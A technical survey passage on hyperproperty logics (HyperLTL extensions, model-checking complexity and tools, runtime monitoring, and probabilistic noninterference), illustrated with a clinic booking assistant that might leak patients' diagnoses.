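Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, proved that neither HyperLTL nor epistemic temporal logic subsumes the other under the ordinary semantics. Clarkson and colleagues had given a theorem that HyperLTL subsumes epistemic temporal logic, but their translation works in an extended semantics, where choosing a trace can also mean choosing an arbitrary pattern of truth values for extra propositions.

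Bozzelli and colleagues illustrate what HyperLTL cannot express with an agent who can count steps but cannot observe $p$. For this agent to know eventually that $p$ is false, there must be some step at which $p$ is false on every trace. The HyperLTL formula $\forall\pi.\,\mathbf{F}\,\neg p_\pi$ is weaker because it allows the step to differ between traces. The requirement is hard to capture because it relates an unlimited number of traces at the same step, while a formula quantifies over only a fixed number. For each $n$, Bozzelli and colleagues construct two systems, only one of which meets the requirement, that no HyperCTL* formula of size below $n$ can distinguish.

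Epistemic logic cannot follow two particular traces through time. For example, it cannot express that $p$ holds on one trace up to a step at which $p$ fails on another, and that the two traces agree on $p$ at every later step.

Deadlines run into the same limit. If a system has, for every $n$, a trace on which the reply arrives at step $n$, then every request gets a reply but no deadline covers all of them. HyperQPTL can express a common deadline because it also has quantifiers over propositions. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, write it as

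$$\exists q.\,\forall\pi.\ \mathbf{F}\,q\land(\neg q)\,\mathbf{U}\,a_\pi.$$

The pattern $q$ is the same for all traces. Its first true step marks the deadline, and $a$ must happen on every trace no later than that step. According to Finkbeiner, HyperQPTL also subsumes epistemic temporal logic.

### Executions that run at different speeds

HyperLTL always compares traces at the same step, so step five of one is compared with step five of another. If the assistant makes everyone the same offer but needs an extra step when the patient's file is thick, then at some step one trace contains the offer and the other doesn't, which violates observational determinism. The violation is a real leak if the colleague can measure how long the assistant takes, and otherwise it is a false alarm.

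Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez address this with Stuttering HyperLTL in *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL*. Each temporal operator has a set of LTL formulas and skips every step at which none of them changes truth value. If the set contains only the public outputs, both of the assistant's traces reduce to "no offer, then offer", and the requirement holds. Their second logic, Context HyperLTL, can move some traces forward while others stay at their current step.

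With this flexibility, no algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system satisfies an arbitrary formula of either logic. The problem becomes decidable for Stuttering HyperLTL if all comparisons between traces use the same set. Observational determinism meets this restriction, but generalized noninterference does not, at least as Bozzelli and colleagues write it, because it uses one set for the secret inputs and another for the public outputs. Asynchronous HyperLTL, a separate logic, quantifies over the possible schedules by which the traces advance.

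There is also a workaround within HyperLTL. Clarkson and colleagues let the system pause at any step, include all the paused versions among its traces, and compare only pairs whose public values change at the same steps.

### Common knowledge and sets of traces

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Distributed systems need common knowledge when several machines must act simultaneously. Each further "everyone knows" brings in more traces, so no fixed number of trace variables is enough to express it.

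In an example from Beutner and colleagues, one agent can observe only the letters $a$ and $d$, and a second agent only $c$ and $d$. Suppose the actual trace is $aaad$, with $d$ repeating forever. The second agent can't distinguish it from $aabd$, the first can't distinguish $aabd$ from $aacd$, and the second can't distinguish $aacd$ from $abcd$. The second letter of $abcd$ is not $a$, so it is not common knowledge that the second letter is $a$. If the actual trace starts with more $a$'s, the chain to such a trace is longer.

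Second-order HyperLTL adds quantifiers over sets of traces. Let $\pi\sim_i\pi'$ mean that agent $i$ cannot distinguish the two traces. The fact $\varphi$ is common knowledge on some trace if

$$\exists\pi.\,\exists X.\ \pi\in X\ \land\ \Big(\forall\pi'\in X.\,\forall\pi''.\ \big(\textstyle\bigvee_i\pi'\sim_i\pi''\big)\to\pi''\in X\Big)\ \land\ \forall\pi'\in X.\ \varphi(\pi').$$

The set $X$ contains the actual trace and every trace reachable from it through a chain of confusions, and $\varphi$ must hold on all of $X$. The logic subsumes HyperQPTL and can also express asynchronous requirements, but model checking (deciding by algorithm whether a system satisfies a formula) is undecidable for it. Beutner and colleagues therefore study a fragment whose quantifiers range only over the smallest or largest sets with a given property. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on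 Finite Structures* (2026) notes that model checking is still undecidable for this fragment, but that algorithms can settle some cases by bounding the sets from above and below.

### How the logics relate

Finkbeiner's survey orders the logics by expressiveness. HyperLTL is strictly weaker than HyperQPTL, and a first-order logic called FO[<,E] lies between them. FO[<,E] quantifies over individual steps and can test whether two steps happen at the same time. S1S[E], which quantifies over sets of steps, is more expressive than HyperQPTL. For single traces, LTL is exactly as expressive as the corresponding first-order logic, but this equivalence no longer holds once formulas compare traces. HyperCTL* extends HyperLTL differently, by adding branching.

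HyperLTL cannot track the nested calls of recursive programs. In *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties*, Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann (2026) extend it to such programs by replacing the LTL part of a formula with an automaton that has a stack. They call one version HyperVPA.

| What HyperLTL lacks | Example | Extension | Model checking on finite-state systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers in mid-execution | The confirmation may reveal the site but not the doctor | HyperCTL* | decidable |
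| A moment shared by all traces | Common deadline, an agent's knowledge | HyperQPTL | decidable |
| Comparison of different steps | Same replies at different speeds | Stuttering HyperLTL | undecidable, with a decidable fragment |
| Quantifiers over sets of traces | Common knowledge | Second-order HyperLTL | undecidable, with approximations |
| A call stack | Secrecy in recursive programs | HyperVPA | decidable for some formulas |

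All of these logics treat a trace as either possible or impossible. Others, such as HyperPCTL, add probabilities.

### What a learned model needs before a formula applies

A HyperLTL formula uses a finite list of true-or-false propositions, and a model checker usually needs a finite-state system that produces the traces. A neural network takes numbers or text instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model has about $10^{4699}$ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so its states are finite but too many to list. Someone must first build a smaller finite-state model of the network, which means deciding what the propositions are, what counts as a step, and which inputs and outputs are public.

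Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, show what such a model looks like for conference reviewing. One reviewer is the observer, the articles assigned to that reviewer are public, and all others are secret. Each review is reduced to one of three verdicts (reject, major revision or accept), and the check covers at most three reviewers and three articles. The results depend on how the editor decides:

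- If the editor always picks the most favourable verdict among an article's reviews, the decision satisfies what Macedo and Pacheco call noninterference, which is observational determinism in the terms used here.
- If the editor may pick any of the article's verdicts, observational determinism fails but generalized noninterference holds.
- If the editor may pick any verdict given to any article, generalized noninterference fails too, because secret reviews now affect which decisions are possible.

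This model omits the text of the reviews and of the editor's letters. If a language model wrote the letters, the wording of a rejection could reveal a secret review, and a proof about verdicts would not rule this out, because two rejections could count as the same output even if their wording differed.

Modeling the language model as a component that may write anything is simpler, but too coarse for either secrecy definition. Like the assistant with the random slot, this model allows every combination of diagnosis and reply. Observational determinism therefore fails and generalized noninterference holds whatever the real assistant does, even if it copies the diagnosis into its reply.

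A finer abstraction helps only if its errors cannot make the real system appear to satisfy a property it violates. If the abstraction includes every trace the real system can produce, and perhaps some extra ones, then the real system is a refinement of it. In that case, if the abstraction satisfies observational determinism with respect to the recorded propositions, so does the real system. The same does not necessarily hold for generalized noninterference or noninference.

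An engineer can define propositions about numerical inputs by thresholds, such as "the risk score is above 0.5", but then 0.49 and 0.51 count as different while 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same. Finkbeiner lists extensions of HyperLTL to real-valued signals and to software with unbounded data, which avoid some of this loss of precision. In 2023 he judged that a single specification language covering privacy, explainability and fairness was not yet achievable.

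## The cost of checking HyperLTL on finite-state systems

Even a small finite-state system can have infinitely many traces, so no algorithm can check a HyperLTL formula by going through them all. Model checkers instead use automata, because one automaton can represent an infinite set of traces, or of pairs or triples of traces. In principle, this method always gives an answer for HyperLTL. The running time depends mostly on how often the formula switches between "for all" and "there is" quantifiers.

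### The algorithm on an assistant with three traces

Finkbeiner describes the basic algorithm in his survey. Take generalized noninterference, where $\pi_3$ must combine the secret inputs of $\pi_1$ with the public side of $\pi_2$. The check has five steps:

1. Negate the formula. The negation describes a violation, which is a pair of traces $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ that no $\pi_3$ matches.
2. Translate the matching condition (the part of the formula after the quantifiers) into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences and accepts those on which it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Here it reads three traces in parallel, one step of each at a time.
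3. Combine the automaton with a copy of the system, so that $\pi_3$ can only be one of the system's traces, and then delete $\pi_3$ from the automaton's input. The new automaton accepts a pair $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ exactly when the system has a matching third trace.
4. Complement this automaton, so that it accepts exactly the pairs without a match.
5. Combine the result with two more copies of the system, one for $\pi_1$ and one for $\pi_2$, and check whether it still accepts anything. If it accepts nothing, the system satisfies the formula.

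The booking assistant that offers two appointments has three traces: A (no diabetes, 20 minutes then 40), B (no diabetes, 40 then 20) and C (diabetes, 20 then 40). They form nine ordered pairs, and the automaton from step 3 accepts eight of them. For example, it accepts C with A because C has C's diagnosis and A's slots. It rejects C with B because no trace has C's diagnosis and B's slots. Only this pair remains after steps 4 and 5, so the formula fails and the pair is the counterexample.

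Observational determinism has only "for all" quantifiers, so its negation has only "there exists" quantifiers, and step 4 is unnecessary. The remaining procedure is self-composition combined with an automaton. Each switch between the two kinds of quantifier adds one complementation.

### What copies and complements cost

If the system has 1,000 states and the automaton from step 2 has three, combining the automaton with two copies of the system gives up to 3 × 1,000² (three million) states. Using three copies gives up to three billion.

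In *TAPAAL HyperLTL*, Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of copying on models of 260 real computer networks. Each of their 3,900 formulas required two, three or four routes between two points that together overload no link. They compared building all the copies in advance with generating joint states only when the search reaches them. For two routes, the methods were about equally fast. For four routes, building the copies in advance ran out of time on more than half of the formulas that the other method solved.

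Complementation can increase the number of states far more. A Büchi automaton may have many runs on the same input and accepts if any one of them succeeds, so its complement must accept exactly when all of them fail. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states doesn't achieve this. The complement has to track the set of states the original could be in, and $n$ states have $2^n$ subsets. For generalized noninterference, step 3 produces up to 3,000 states, so the complement can need $2^{3000}$, or about $10^{903}$. For infinite sequences the worst case is higher still, because the complement has to track more than these subsets.

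Complexity theory states these costs as a function of the system's size, with the formula held fixed. The table gives Finkbeiner's summary for three shapes of system:

| Switches between "for all" and "there is" | Trees | Acyclic graphs | Any finite system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | NL | NL |
| One | L | NP or coNP | PSPACE |
| Two | L | second level of the polynomial hierarchy | EXPSPACE |
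| Each further one | L | one level higher | one more exponential |

- L means that logarithmic memory is enough, which is room for a fixed number of pointers into the system. NL allows the same memory to an algorithm that may also guess, and every problem in NL has a polynomial-time algorithm.
- NP contains the problems where a short certificate can prove a "yes", and coNP those where one can prove a "no".
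- PSPACE means memory polynomial in the system's size, though the running time may be exponential. EXPSPACE means exponential memory.

Observational determinism is therefore in NL, because the algorithm only has to store its position in each of two copies of the system. Generalized noninterference is in PSPACE even though the complement is huge, because each state of the complement takes only polynomial space to write down and the algorithm can explore the complement without storing all of it. If the formula is part of the input and may have any number of quantifier switches, no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the time or space needed.

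Checking trees takes little computation because they have few traces for their size. Suppose an assistant offers 20 appointments in a row, each of 20 or 40 minutes. An acyclic graph can represent all $2^{20}$ possible traces, roughly a million, with about 40 states, while a tree needs a separate branch for each trace. On an acyclic graph, checking a "for all, there is" formula with one switch is in coNP, because a short certificate (the traces that lack a match) proves a violation.

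### Specifications that no system can meet

Model checking determines whether a particular system satisfies a formula. A formula is satisfiable if any system could satisfy it. Checking satisfiability matters because requirements can contradict one another without anyone noticing. An engineer who model-checks designs against a contradictory specification will see every one fail, and may not realise that the specification is at fault.

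Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic*, give an example that combines generalized noninterference with the functional requirement that the output always equal the secret input. A system whose secret never varies satisfies both, although they look contradictory. Once they add the requirement that at least two different secret inputs occur, no system satisfies all three. In the clinic, this would correspond to requiring slot lengths to reflect the diagnosis in a system that serves patients with and without diabetes.

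A satisfiability check can also show whether one requirement implies another, because $\varphi_A$ implies $\varphi_B$ exactly when no system satisfies $\varphi_A$ and violates $\varphi_B$. Beutner and Finkbeiner used this method to compare versions of noninference and generalized noninterference limited to a few steps, and found that neither implies the other. Generalized noninterference doesn't imply noninference because a system can satisfy it without having any trace with a blank secret, which noninference requires. If the secret is blank throughout some trace, generalized noninterference does imply noninference.

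The order of the quantifiers decides whether an algorithm exists:

- Without a switch, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.
- If every "there is" comes before every "for all", it is EXPSPACE-complete. A satisfiable formula with $n$ "there is" quantifiers never needs more than $n$ traces, so the search is finite.
- If "there is" may follow "for all", it is undecidable, and both noninference and generalized noninterference have this form.

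The third case is hard because some of these formulas can be satisfied only by systems with infinitely many traces. Beutner and Finkbeiner's example requires that a proposition $a$ holds at the first step of some trace, that it holds at most once on each trace, and that whenever it holds at some step of one trace, it holds one step later on another. Each trace where $a$ holds then requires a new one, and formulas can use such chains of traces to describe a computation that never stops. Model checking avoids the problem because the system, and therefore its set of traces, is given.

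Although checking a specification for contradictions is undecidable in general, many practical formulas are easier to handle. If the condition after the quantifiers is a safety condition, as it is in both secrecy requirements, some procedures will eventually find any contradiction, but they may run forever if the specification is consistent. Such a formula need not express a hypersafety property, and generalized noninterference is an example that does not. Some narrower "for all, there is" fragments are fully decidable, such as formulas with a single "for all" whose condition is one "eventually" applied to facts a fixed number of steps ahead.

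Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool, FOLHyper, uses this. It translates a HyperLTL formula into first-order logic, with traces and time steps as the objects, and passes the result to an existing theorem prover. FOLHyper proved the contradiction above in a quarter of a second. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe it as the first tool that can prove a contradiction for any order of quantifiers.

FOLHyper is weaker at showing that a specification is consistent. On random formulas with one "for all", FOLHyper with its default prover solved between 45 and 70 per cent within ten seconds. MGHyper, an older tool that searches for small sets of traces, solved at least 95 per cent. However, most of these formulas hold for a single trace, which suits MGHyper. MGHyper also can never prove a contradiction. None of the provers that Beutner and Finkbeiner tried could handle the formula that forces infinitely many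 traces.

### What the tools guarantee

AutoHyper implements the five-step algorithm for any order of quantifiers. Given enough time and memory, it always reaches a correct verdict. It can also avoid building all of the last and largest complement by using a language inclusion checker, which tests directly whether the automaton from step 3 accepts every pair of the system's traces. The checker builds only the parts of the complement that its search reaches.

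AutoHyper still lists every state of the system explicitly. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) keeps the algorithm but shrinks the system first. Its running example is a program that compares a secret three-bit PIN with an internal number, which decreases over time and also affects a public result. The requirement is that for every trace under a fair scheduler (one that never neglects a thread forever), some trace with a different PIN ends with the same result. The system has 9,342 states when every variable is part of the state. The PIN never changes, and the scheduler's choice of thread is free at every step, so OmegaHyper moves both from the states to conditions on the transitions. This reduces the system to 731 states, and merging states with equivalent behaviour reduces it to 606.

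The automaton from step 3 also shrinks, from 11,187 states to 2,802, and then to 1,069 after merging. OmegaHyper then found a violation in 0.7 seconds, but AutoHyper could not decide this version. When the internal number reaches the PIN, the comparison succeeds and changes the result. The lowest bit of the final result is 0 exactly when the PIN is 001, so someone who sees that bit learns whether the PIN is 001.

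HyperQB, a bounded model checker, follows the system for only a fixed number of steps and translates the question into a logical formula for a solver. It must treat anything unresolved after those steps either pessimistically, which can prove that the requirement holds, or optimistically, which can prove a violation. Each check can therefore be conclusive in only one direction, unless the system halts within the bound. HyperLasso, a newer bounded tool, looks for counterexamples that end in a repeating loop. It can refute "for all, there is" requirements but not prove them.

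Pacheco compared these tools on 120 published benchmarks, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. FOLHyper solves a different problem, so its times in the table come from Beutner and Finkbeiner's own tests.

| Tool | What an answer guarantees | Example times |
|---|---|---|
| AutoHyper | a correct verdict for any formula, if it finishes | PIN program: 12 s with 2 bits, no verdict with 3; robot plan with about $10^7$ joint states: 318 s |
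| OmegaHyper | the same | PIN program: 0.4 s with 2 bits, 3.1 s with 4; same robot plan: 1.1 s |
| HyperQB | a verdict in one direction, or in both if the system halts within the bound | same robot plan: 366 s; a keypad model: under 0.1 s, against 2.2 s for OmegaHyper |
| FOLHyper | whether any system can meet the formula, if it finishes | six hand-made specifications: under 0.4 s each |

OmegaHyper decided 113 of the 120 benchmarks, including 22 that neither AutoHyper nor an intermediate version of it could decide. These are the developer's own measurements. Some of AutoHyper's failures also don't reflect its speed, because it can't read the format of many of the models. Almost every benchmark has at most one switch between quantifiers, so the comparison hardly tests complementation in the middle of a formula, which in theory requires the most computation.

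The benchmarks include Macedo and Pacheco's conference-reviewing model, which shows how much time one quantifier switch can add. For the editor who always picks the most favourable verdict, with 3 reviewers and 2 articles, OmegaHyper proved observational determinism in 6.9 seconds and generalized noninterference in 254 seconds. With 3 reviewers and 3 articles, no tool could prove generalized noninterference for this editor. The property is false for the editor who may pick any verdict given to any article, and HyperLasso refuted it at that size in 1.7 seconds, although the model has about $10^{28}$ joint states. A short counterexample can be easy to find in a system far too large for a proof. Of the 37 benchmarks that OmegaHyper decided and no bounded tool did, 34 needed a proof that no witness exists.

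Some tools avoid complementation by treating a "for all, there is" formula as a game. One player builds the "for all" traces step by step, and the other builds the matching trace at the same pace. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula holds. The method can miss valid matches because the second player can't look ahead. Suppose the matching trace must enter one of two internal states at the first step, and this choice fixes its second appointment. The player has to choose before seeing the second appointment on the other trace, and may guess wrong even though a match exists. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* solves this problem by giving the player selected facts about the future.

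### Where model checking has no algorithm

The extensions of HyperLTL that compare traces running at different speeds make model checking undecidable. Regaud and Zimmermann (2025), in *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts*, proved that this problem is exactly as hard as deciding which statements of second-order arithmetic are true. These statements are about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, and can use any mixture of "for all" and "there is". By comparison, the halting problem, the standard example of an undecidable problem, needs only one "there is", for the number of steps after which a program stops. Model checking is already as hard as second-order arithmetic for Stuttering HyperLTL and Context HyperLTL separately.

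No procedure is guaranteed to find every violation, and none is guaranteed to confirm every correct system, even with unlimited running time.

The difficulty comes from the number of traces. An assistant that offers either 20 or 40 minutes at every step forever has only two states, but it has a different trace for every set of natural numbers, where the set contains the steps at which it offers 40. A formula that quantifies over traces can therefore quantify over sets of numbers, and because it can also compare different steps, it can express arithmetic on those numbers. Satisfiability is no harder than for HyperLTL, because every satisfiable formula of these logics holds for some countable set of traces, whereas the assistant's set of traces is uncountable.

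Asynchronous HyperLTL has the same model-checking complexity. Regaud and Zimmermann (2026) showed this in *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL*, both for formulas that must hold under at least one schedule for advancing the traces and for those that must hold under every schedule. The decidable fragment of Stuttering HyperLTL has the same model-checking complexity as HyperLTL.

Model checking is harder still when formulas can quantify over sets of traces. For full second-order HyperLTL, it is equivalent to truth in third-order arithmetic, which allows quantification over sets of sets of numbers. According to *The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2025), restricting the set quantifiers to smallest sets closed under a rule still lets formulas express common knowledge, but lowers the complexity only to that of truth in second-order arithmetic.

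The problem becomes decidable when the system has no loops. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* proves that checking the full second-order logic needs at most polynomial memory on trees and exponential memory on acyclic graphs. With the smallest-set restriction, checking takes polynomial time on trees and exponential time on acyclic graphs. These bounds apply to a log of finished sessions but not to a system that runs forever, which has loops.

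### Monitoring a running system

Runtime monitoring checks traces while a system produces them. A monitor needs only a record of the system's inputs and outputs, not a finite-state model, so monitoring is an option for software that is too large or too opaque to model-check, though it gives a weaker guarantee.

Finkbeiner distinguishes two settings. In the parallel setting, a fixed number of runs proceed side by side, and the monitor receives one step of each at a time. This happens, for example, when an operator runs several copies of a program on different secrets. In the sequential setting, runs arrive one after another, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

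A sequential monitor has to store earlier sessions because any of them may conflict with a later one. For example, a colleague's request for Tuesday might get a 40-minute slot in March, and the same request might get 20 minutes in September. A monitor that has discarded the March session misses this violation of observational determinism.

For formulas that have only "for all" quantifiers followed by a safety condition, the basic algorithm translates that condition into an automaton that recognises violations. When a new trace arrives, the algorithm runs the automaton on every combination of traces that includes the new one. After 1,000 sessions, the next session adds 2,001 ordered pairs for a formula with two traces, and 3,003,001 ordered triples for one with three.

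The monitoring tool RVHyper reduces this work by checking each pair of traces in only one order when the formula is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two traces doesn't change the result. It also saves memory by storing sessions as a tree, so that shared beginnings are stored only once. When each session is a single request and reply, checking observational determinism requires storing only one reply per distinct request, which is enough to detect any later disagreement.

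Saving memory can make checking slower for more complex requirements. A monitor for second-order formulas rechecks all its stored traces as the store grows. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* notes that merging the traces' shared endings, as well as their shared beginnings, turns the tree that stores them into an acyclic graph. The graph can be exponentially smaller than the tree, but checking it is exponentially harder relative to its size.

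The quantifiers in a formula determine what a monitor can conclude. A monitor can refute observational determinism, which is hypersafety, but can never confirm it, since a later session may always conflict with an earlier one. It can't refute generalized noninterference, which is hyperliveness. It also can't confirm it, because a new session may need a match that the system cannot produce. One session can confirm a requirement with only an existential quantifier, such as "there is a trace where the assistant offers a Friday slot", but no number of sessions can refute it.

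In Finkbeiner's semantics for finite traces, the comparison stops at the end of the shortest trace, so comparing a three-message session with a ten-message one covers only the first three messages of each.

A monitor for observational determinism can detect a conflict only between sessions with identical requests. When requests are free text, it may have very little to compare, because two colleagues rarely phrase a question in exactly the same words. A year without a violation may mean only that no request was repeated. The clinic can make the monitor more useful by replaying each request with a different diagnosis in the file and comparing the two replies, which makes the monitoring parallel instead of sequential.

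## Noninterference for systems that make random choices

Replaying a request with a different diagnosis and comparing the two replies works only if the assistant is deterministic. An assistant that makes random choices may answer the same request differently even when the diagnosis stays the same, so the test should check whether the diagnosis changes the probability of each reply.

### When every reply is possible

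Generalized noninterference allows random choices but ignores their probabilities, so it accepts even the assistant that copies the diagnosis 99 times in 100.

For language models the problem is worse. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

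$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so apart from rounding, every token has a positive probability at every step. If the assistant samples from this full distribution, it can produce any reply, whatever diagnosis is in the file. It therefore satisfies generalized noninterference even if it is instructed to begin every reply with the diagnosis. Every model that samples this way satisfies the property, so the clinic can't use it to check whether the assistant leaks diagnoses.

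Many deployments sample only from the most likely tokens, such as the top 50. This makes some replies impossible, so generalized noninterference can fail, often for reasons that have little to do with leakage. If a token ranks 50th with one diagnosis and 51st with another, the requirement can fail even though the model gives it a probability of about 0.0001 in both cases. A drop in a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 does not violate the requirement if the token stays in the top 50.

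### Equal output distributions

Probabilistic noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to the probability of any public output. For the booking assistant, this means that for every request $r$, every reply $o$ and any two diagnoses $d$ and $d'$,

$$\Pr[\mathrm{reply}=o \mid r,d]=\Pr[\mathrm{reply}=o\mid r,d'].$$

By Bayes' rule, seeing a reply multiplies the colleague's odds that the patient has diabetes by the ratio of two such probabilities. If the ratio is always 1, the colleague learns nothing from the reply, whatever the colleague believed beforehand.

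In the one-bit clinic, let $p_1$ be the probability that a patient with diabetes gets a 40-minute slot, and $p_0$ the probability for a patient without diabetes. Each secrecy definition becomes a condition on these two numbers:

| Requirement | Holds when |
|---|---|
| Observational determinism | $p_0$ and $p_1$ are both 0 or both 1 |
| Probabilistic noninterference | $p_0=p_1$ |
| Generalized noninterference | both are 0, both are 1, or both lie strictly between |

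The assistant that tosses a fair coin satisfies probabilistic noninterference but violates observational determinism. The assistant with $p_1=0.99$ and $p_0=0.01$ violates probabilistic noninterference, even though it satisfies generalized noninterference. Both assistants have the same four traces, so no requirement on sets of traces can distinguish them unless the traces also record probabilities.

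A program can leak through probabilities without ever copying the secret. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, discuss a classic example with two threads that run side by side, where `h` is secret and the final value of `l` is public:

```
thread 1:  while h > 0: h = h - 1
           l = 2
thread 2:  l = 1
```

Suppose a scheduler tosses a fair coin before each step to decide which unfinished thread moves. The final value of `l` is 1 only if thread 2 goes last, so the coin must choose thread 1 $2h+2$ times in a row. This has probability 1/4 if `h` starts at 0, 1/16 if it starts at 1 and 1/4096 if it starts at 5. Both final values are possible for every `h`, so the program satisfies generalized noninterference, but an observer who sees a 1 has strong evidence that `h` was small.

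### Secrets that arrive during a conversation

The definition above compares two runs with different diagnoses at the start. In a longer session, secrets may arrive later and replies may depend on earlier replies. James Gray's definition from 1991 covers this case. Let $H$, $L$ and $O$ be the secret inputs, public inputs and public outputs of the first $n$ steps. For every $n$, every such history with positive probability and every possible next output $o$, Gray requires

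$$\Pr[o_{n+1}=o\mid H,L,O]=\Pr[o_{n+1}=o\mid L,O].$$

In words, once we know the public past, knowing the secret past as well doesn't help us predict the next output. The right-hand side is an average over the secret histories that fit the public one, so the equation holds for all of them only if they all give the same probability. (An assistant that may never reply needs additional conditions.)

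Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026) note in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* that other work uses a weaker version, which requires only that the initial secret not affect the distribution of public traces. Suppose every session starts with the same file, and a test result arrives halfway through that is positive with probability 0.3. The assistant then offers a 40-minute slot with probability 0.9 if the result is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. The weaker version holds because all sessions start the same way. Gray's version fails because the probability of a 40-minute slot is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 given only the public past, but 0.9 given the positive result as well.

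The condition also has to include past outputs. In the earlier example, the assistant gives patients without diabetes two slots of equal length and patients with diabetes one 20-minute slot and one 40-minute slot. Here a fair coin decides the first slot. If that slot lasted 20 minutes, a patient with diabetes is certain to get 40 minutes next. If one patient in ten has diabetes, the probability of a 40-minute second slot given only the public past is 0.1.

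These conditional probabilities depend on a model of how the inputs are generated. If the test result in the model is positive exactly when the colleague's request mentions oncology, the public past already determines the secret, and the equation holds however the assistant uses the result. A check should therefore use a model in which every secret can occur with every public input. Carelli and Finkbeiner achieve this in their formalisation of secrecy for an encryption system by generating the messages uniformly at random.

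### HyperPCTL

HyperPCTL, which Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour introduced, is a logic for comparing probabilities across executions. It describes Markov chains, which are finite-state systems where each state has a fixed probability of moving to each other state. Its quantifiers range over states instead of traces, and $\mathbb{P}$ stands for the probability of what happens from those states onward. Suppose the chain has one starting state per diagnosis, all with the same request. Equal chances of a 40-minute slot then become

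$$\forall\sigma.\,\forall\sigma'.\ (\mathit{start}_\sigma\land\mathit{start}_{\sigma'})\to\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{long}_\sigma)=\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{long}_{\sigma'}).$$

The formula holds if, from any two starting states, the assistant eventually offers a long slot with the same probability, even if the routes differ. In an example from Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, one starting state reaches the target directly with probability 0.4 and through another state with probability 0.2 × 0.2. The other starting state reaches it directly with probability 0.3 and indirectly with probability 0.7 × 0.2. Both totals are 0.44, so the formula holds.

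The model-checking algorithm uses self-composition, with one copy of the chain per quantifier, and computes the probabilities on the joint states by solving linear equations. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain, even if the formula switches between "for all" and "there is". Such switches make model checking much harder in HyperLTL because its variables range over infinitely many traces, while the variables here range over the chain's finitely many states. The problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers.

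HyperPCTL has no conditional probabilities, so it cannot express Gray's definition. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) extends it to HyperPCTL*, which can also choose random paths and nest temporal operators freely. The paper's formula for probabilistic noninterference shows why conditioning matters. It compares the probability of "if the secret is 0, the output is 0" with that of "if the secret is 1, the output is 0". These are not conditional probabilities, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

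Because the secret in their program is a fair coin flip, the comparison works, although it halves every difference. If the secret were 1 in only 10% of runs, a program that ignored it and output a fair coin flip would give 0.55 for the first statement and 0.95 for the second, so the formula would falsely indicate a leak.

HyperPCTL* can express a conditional probability by dividing one probability by another, as Wang and colleagues do in a formula for causation. Gray's definition would need a separate division for each possible history, and the number of histories has no limit.

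### Disintegration Temporal Logic

Carelli and Finkbeiner designed Disintegration Temporal Logic (DTL) to condition on whole histories. Its main operator is $\mathbb{P}(\varphi\mid[A],B)$, the probability of $\varphi$ given the values of the propositions in $A$ up to now and the values of those in $B$ for the entire execution, including the future. With one proposition each for the secret input $h$, the public input $l$ and the output $o$, Gray's definition becomes

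$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbf{G}\big(\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{X}\,o\mid[h,l,o])=\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{X}\,o\mid[l,o])\big)\Big)=1.$$

The inner equation compares the two predictions of the next output, $\mathbf{G}$ requires them to be equal at every step, and the outer $\mathbb{P}(\ldots)=1$ requires this on all traces except a set of probability zero. The formula works for models where an output appears one step after the inputs that affect it. If the output copied a fresh random secret within the same step, both predictions would be 1/2 and the formula would hold despite the leak.

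The usual definition of conditional probability, $\Pr(A\mid B)=\Pr(A\cap B)/\Pr(B)$, can fail when the condition is an entire infinite execution, because a single infinite sequence of coin flips has probability zero. Measure disintegration, a standard construction in probability theory, solves this problem by splitting a joint distribution into conditional distributions that average back to the original. Carelli and Finkbeiner prove that one can compute these conditional distributions as a limit, by conditioning on longer and longer finite beginnings of the sequence. The limit exists except on a set of sequences with probability zero.

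Conditioning on the future is useful when an environment acts on the system. An example of theirs, adapted to the clinic, is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbb{P}(\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{leak}\mid\mathit{requests})>0.4\big)>0.1.$$

In words, with probability above 0.1, colleagues send a stream of requests that makes the assistant leak a diagnosis with probability above 0.4. This can be true even if the probability of a leak averaged over all request streams is only 0.05, so the average alone would not show that the risk is concentrated in some streams.

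No algorithm can decide whether a Markov chain satisfies an arbitrary DTL formula. Carelli and Finkbeiner prove this with probabilistic automata, which read a word letter by letter and change state at random after each letter. It is known to be undecidable whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. A Markov chain can generate all words at random, and a DTL formula can then express the condition that some finite history makes the conditional probability of acceptance exceed 1/2.

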